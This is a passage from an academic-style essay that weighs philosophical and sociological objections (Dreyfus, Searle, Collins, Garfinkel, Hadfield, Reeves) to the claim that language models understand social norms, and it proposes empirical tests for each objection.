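The regress is a good objection to the idea that understanding consists entirely of consulting stated rules. Dreyfus used it against programs that stored common sense as a long list of statements. In practice, such a program stops consulting rules when it reaches a mechanical check, such as whether the word "dinner" appears in a description, but this check is too crude to sort cases as people would.

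When a trained network receives the story about the pizza, it computes a probability for each possible next token by combining the text with its parameters through many multiplications and additions, without consulting a list. This process is also mechanical, but training has shaped it on a vast number of examples. A tester can find out whether the network sorts dinners as people do, but we can't settle that in advance from the regress argument.

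The network does arithmetic, but it doesn't follow the rules of multiplication by interpreting them, just as a planet orbits without working out its path from the law of gravity. Dreyfus himself distinguished between a law that describes a process and a rule that somebody follows. If obeying describable laws ruled out understanding, brains couldn't understand anything either.

The regress still matters when a tester gives a model a written norm, because something other than the norm has to determine when the norm applies. The network sometimes does this correctly. GPT-4.1 resolved nearly every ambiguous request in SNIC once it had the norms, but five NormBank entries hardly helped Gemini 3 Pro in *NormAct*.

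By 1992 Dreyfus had a different objection to networks, about how they generalise. Any finite set of examples fits many patterns. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add two but, on reaching 1,000, continues with 1,004 and 1,008, believing he is still doing the same thing. Dreyfus argued that a network would generalise as we do only if it shared our sense of what is similar and relevant, and that this sense comes from having human needs, emotions and something like a human body. The modules that Wynn and colleagues tested made a mistake like the pupil's when they treated the words "side" and "velmish" as part of the norm, an interpretation that also fitted the transcripts.

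This objection can be tested. Dreyfus would be wrong if a model without a body reliably extended norms to new physical situations as people do, especially situations that people seldom write about. A tester could film pairs of strangers standing at different distances in bars, lifts and hospital corridors, and compare a model's ratings of the distances with people's. For now, Tong and colleagues' finding that models do badly at judging what somebody else can see supports Dreyfus, but only weakly, because later models may do better, as they often have after failures of this kind.

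In 1992 Searle welcomed neural-network models for showing how a system might turn meaningful input into meaningful output with no rules in between, so his account of the Background does not by itself exclude language models. His earlier Chinese room argument does. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English instruction book for matching Chinese symbols. His written answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and the system as a whole might understand. Whether or not that reply succeeds, no test result could count against Searle, because he grants perfect answers from the start.

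### Belonging to a society

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, thinks Dreyfus misidentified the obstacle. Balancing on a bicycle is a bodily skill, and engineers can write equations for it and build a machine that does it. Riding in traffic is harder to capture because it depends on what the drivers and cyclists of a particular town expect of one another, and those expectations keep changing. Collins calls knowledge of such expectations collective tacit knowledge. It belongs to a society, and individuals keep up with it by living in that society.

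Collins has a personal reason to put less weight on the body. He had never done gravitational wave physics himself, but after years of talking to physicists who did, he answered technical questions so well that a panel of specialists could not tell him from a physicist. This brings him surprisingly close to Strimling and colleagues, since it implies that language alone can convey a great deal. But the physicists could correct Collins and tell him what had changed since his last visit, whereas a model's training text stops at some date and can't respond to its mistakes.

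One of Collins's examples is a writer who announces that he will misspell "weird" to prove a point, and then does. A good copy-editor leaves the mistake alone. To know she should, she has to understand what the writer is doing and how readers will take it, and Collins thinks only a member of society can understand this.

A current assistant would very probably leave the word alone too. A very large part of a society's conversation is now written, and a model can read this week's messages in its prompt even if its training ended last year. Collins can cite Eriksson and colleagues' finding that three of four models tracked twenty years of changing norms less well than a simple guess that every norm had loosened. But that study tested what the models knew about past changes, not whether they can catch up with a change when given fresh evidence of it.

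Collins accepts that a machine could prove him wrong, and suggests a demanding version of the Turing test in which expert judges question the machine at length. A smaller test would address the core of his claim. The tester would find expectations that arose in some group after a model's training ended, then give a few weeks of the group's messages to the model and to former members who have been away. If the model caught up as well as the former members did, continuous membership would not be necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in *LoSoNA* suggest that it might do well on this test with a hint and badly without one.

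### The other violinist

Judging by his remark about the other violinist, Garfinkel thought much of ELIZA's apparent understanding came from users interpreting its replies. In his experiments with random advice, people were often more satisfied because they had to work out what the answers meant.

Garfinkel did not think that they were deluded. In a 1964 discussion, the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that witches are obviously not real and that sociologists should say so. Garfinkel told Goffman he had "better believe in witches" or he wasn't doing his job. He meant that a sociologist has to explain how people's actions make someone a witch in their community, with real consequences. Similarly, he would study how a person and a program together produce an exchange that makes sense, without asking whether the understanding is inside the machine. No benchmark score could refute this approach,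 since it doesn't treat understanding as something either party has alone.

Pütz and Esposito also argue that a program can take part in communication without understanding anything, as long as people find its replies informative. They draw on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication doesn't require people to share thoughts. Each listener makes her own sense of a message, using her own history and interests. On this account a chatbot's performance is "parasitic on the intelligence" of the person using it. Pütz and Esposito point out that a chatbot processes the whole conversation again at every turn, while people remember what they took each other to be doing. They conclude that a chatbot keeps no alternative interpretation for when the first one fails.

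However, in many tests, no partner helps the model. Nobody corrected GPT-4's answers about Jill's curtains, and it identified the likelier explanation of Lisa's remark as soon as Strachan and colleagues asked it to compare the explanations. Pütz and Esposito could reply that a model also depends on the intelligence of everyone who wrote its training text, as they say themselves. But a model can still have an ability that came from other people, just as children have manners they learned from others.

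They also treat their evidence unevenly, counting ChatGPT's mistake about the violin and the bottle against the model but calling its correct account accidental. If they attribute every success to luck or to the user's work, no result could count against their conclusion.

Their claim about the user's work can be tested if they stop interpreting successes that way. After a mistaken reply, the user could give either the full correction ("the bottle broke, not the violin") or only a puzzled "Hm?". As a control, he would also say "Hm?" after correct replies. If the model found its mistakes nearly as often after "Hm?" as after the full correction, and kept its correct replies, the user's work could not explain the model's success, because he would have contributed almost nothing except a sign that something might be wrong.

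### Knowing norms and finding them out

A new employee may know hundreds of norms and still not know which ones her colleagues enforce. She needs what Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call normative competence in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which is the ability to notice a sanction, work out which act provoked it, and behave differently from then on. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) used a similar term earlier, in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, and wanted to formalise how people represent, learn, activate, update and use norms.

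Hadfield and her co-authors argue that no list of norms could replace this ability. Nobody can give an agent instructions for every situation, so people fill the gaps by appealing to wider norms and laws, which also have gaps. This looks like the regress of rules, but it is resolved differently. Societies settle unclear cases through courts, and small groups do so through discussion, criticism and mockery. An agent can't deduce the outcome beforehand, so it has to keep watching what people actually punish.

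One of their examples is an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A local official urges the retailer to drop one of them. It matters a great deal whether the supplier is accused of unfair labour practices or of insulting a wealthy resident. A general rule against dealing with wrongdoers isn't enough here, because the agent has to judge which accusation the community would consider a proper reason for a boycott.

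*NormGym* supports the distinction. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not discovering what the norm was. The researchers also trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' moves. Its success rate on norms it had not trained on rose from zero to 13.7%, but its beliefs about the norm still hardly changed when it watched other agents. Practice with some norms evidently gave it little general ability to discover new ones.

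Even so, the two abilities are less separate than the definition implies, because people use norms they know to work out ones they don't. Suppose the new employee puts her coffee on the meeting table, interrupts the manager to correct a date, and notices that everyone has gone quiet. By Bayes' rule,

P(norm | silence) ∝ P(silence | norm) × P(norm)

A ban on interrupting and a ban on cups would explain the silence equally well. If she thinks that 60% of offices discourage interrupting the manager and 1% ban cups, the first explanation is sixty times as likely. She gets those estimates from her background expectancies. *NormGym* and the debate experiments of Wynn and colleagues use arbitrary norms so that such knowledge is useless. This is a sensible way to isolate learning, but a model could fail in their simulated groups and still do well in an office.

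Another difficulty is that a dog that stops climbing on the sofa after a few scoldings seems to satisfy the basic definition. Hadfield and her co-authors have in mind a richer idea from Adam Smith, the "impartial spectator", an imagined observer whose judgement we consult about our own conduct. This involves more than predicting blame, because a decent person also avoids what deserves blame when nobody would notice. It is closer to what Garfinkel found, since the people in his exercises thought they were entitled to better treatment. None of the hidden-norm tests measures this sense of what deserves blame. A test could have a group scold the model for something a third member did, or let a clear offence pass, and see whether the model still identified which act was wrong.

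The central distinction would not be useful if, across many models, scores on familiar norms fully predicted success in unfamiliar groups. It would also be in doubt if models followed a group's norms equally well after every sanction was removed from its behaviour, because they would not be relying on the ability that Hadfield and her co-authors define.

### Predicting someone and responding to them

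Matthew Riemer and colleagues make a related distinction between literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, and functional theory of mind, the ability to act sensibly in response. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, a player with only literal theory of mind can predict rock and still fail to play paper. Riemer and colleagues found that language models made this kind of mistake even with partners whose strategies were extremely simple, and concluded that benchmarks of questions about stories measure the wrong thing.

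The distinction applies to much of the evidence on breaches. In a faux pas test, a model has to give a prediction or an explanation, and it may give the right one without that answer affecting what it does next. In the leaving-party example, it could explain what was wrong with Tom's message and then send an equally bad one.

Unlike a game, a conversation usually has no fixed definition of success. A model that offers sympathy in a group that never does may simply have a different aim from the tester's. Functional tests of social norms therefore need to make the goal explicit, as *NormGym* does with its tasks and penalties. Otherwise, they test a model's ability and inclination together.

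Good responses don't guarantee good predictions either. A newcomer who copies her colleagues will often act correctly without knowing what they expect. A tester therefore has to measure both abilities in the same situation, first collecting the model's action and then asking in a separate session what the other people would think of it. If models that predicted correctly almost always acted on the prediction when they had a clear reason to, the distinction between predicting and responding would still make sense, but it would no longer explain any failures, and Riemer and colleagues' criticism of story benchmarks would be much weaker.

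### Are the two fields asking the same question?

All these proposed tests assume that Garfinkel's successors and AI researchers mean roughly the same thing by "understanding". Reeves (2022) doubts this in *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence*. Ethnomethodology is Garfinkel's name for the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday life. Reeves wonders whether its practitioners can have a useful exchange with people who think of social life in such different terms, and warns that the discussion may reach a stalemate.

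Reeves draws on a 1995 critique by the sociologist Graham Button and colleagues, who accused AI research of a category mistake. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated this kind of mistake with a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. The visitor has misunderstood what sort of thing a university is. Button and colleagues thought that researchers who look for understanding inside a program make the same mistake. Reeves applies their criticism to neural networks as well as to programs that manipulate symbols.

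He is especially wary of everyday words that researchers give a technical meaning, such as "learning" or "recognition", because people then repeat the results as if the words had their everyday meaning. This can easily happen with tests of norms. A paper may clearly define accuracy as closeness to the average rating given by some 40 people. If a news story then says that AI understands manners better than we do, it is making a different claim.

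In the 1980s, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people struggling with a photocopier's help system. According to Reeves, she showed that AI researchers had swapped the problem of how people interact with machines for an easier one. Asking a model to rate a phone call at dinner arguably swaps Garfinkel's problem for an easier one too.

The best answer to Reeves is that researchers can share a topic without agreeing on what understanding is. In *AI in situated action*, Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues (2024) reviewed 53 studies of people interacting with robots, voice assistants and similar systems. They deliberately took the label "AI" at face value and left open whether any of the machines was intelligent. The three main themes were miscommunication, how interactions begin and end, and what people do without words. A developer could use findings about where conversations break down without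 accepting any of Garfinkel's theory. This answer is only partial, because Mlynář and colleagues also say that such research has not substantially changed how people design and test technology.

The charge of a category mistake is about what scores mean, so no score could refute it. Reeves's doubt about whether researchers in the two fields can talk to each other is easier to test. Conversation analysts could use recordings of people to predict which replies would cause trouble for a chatbot's users, and developers could check those predictions against their own measures. If the analysts' predictions were clearly better than those from the developers' existing tests, the two groups would have found at least one question in common.
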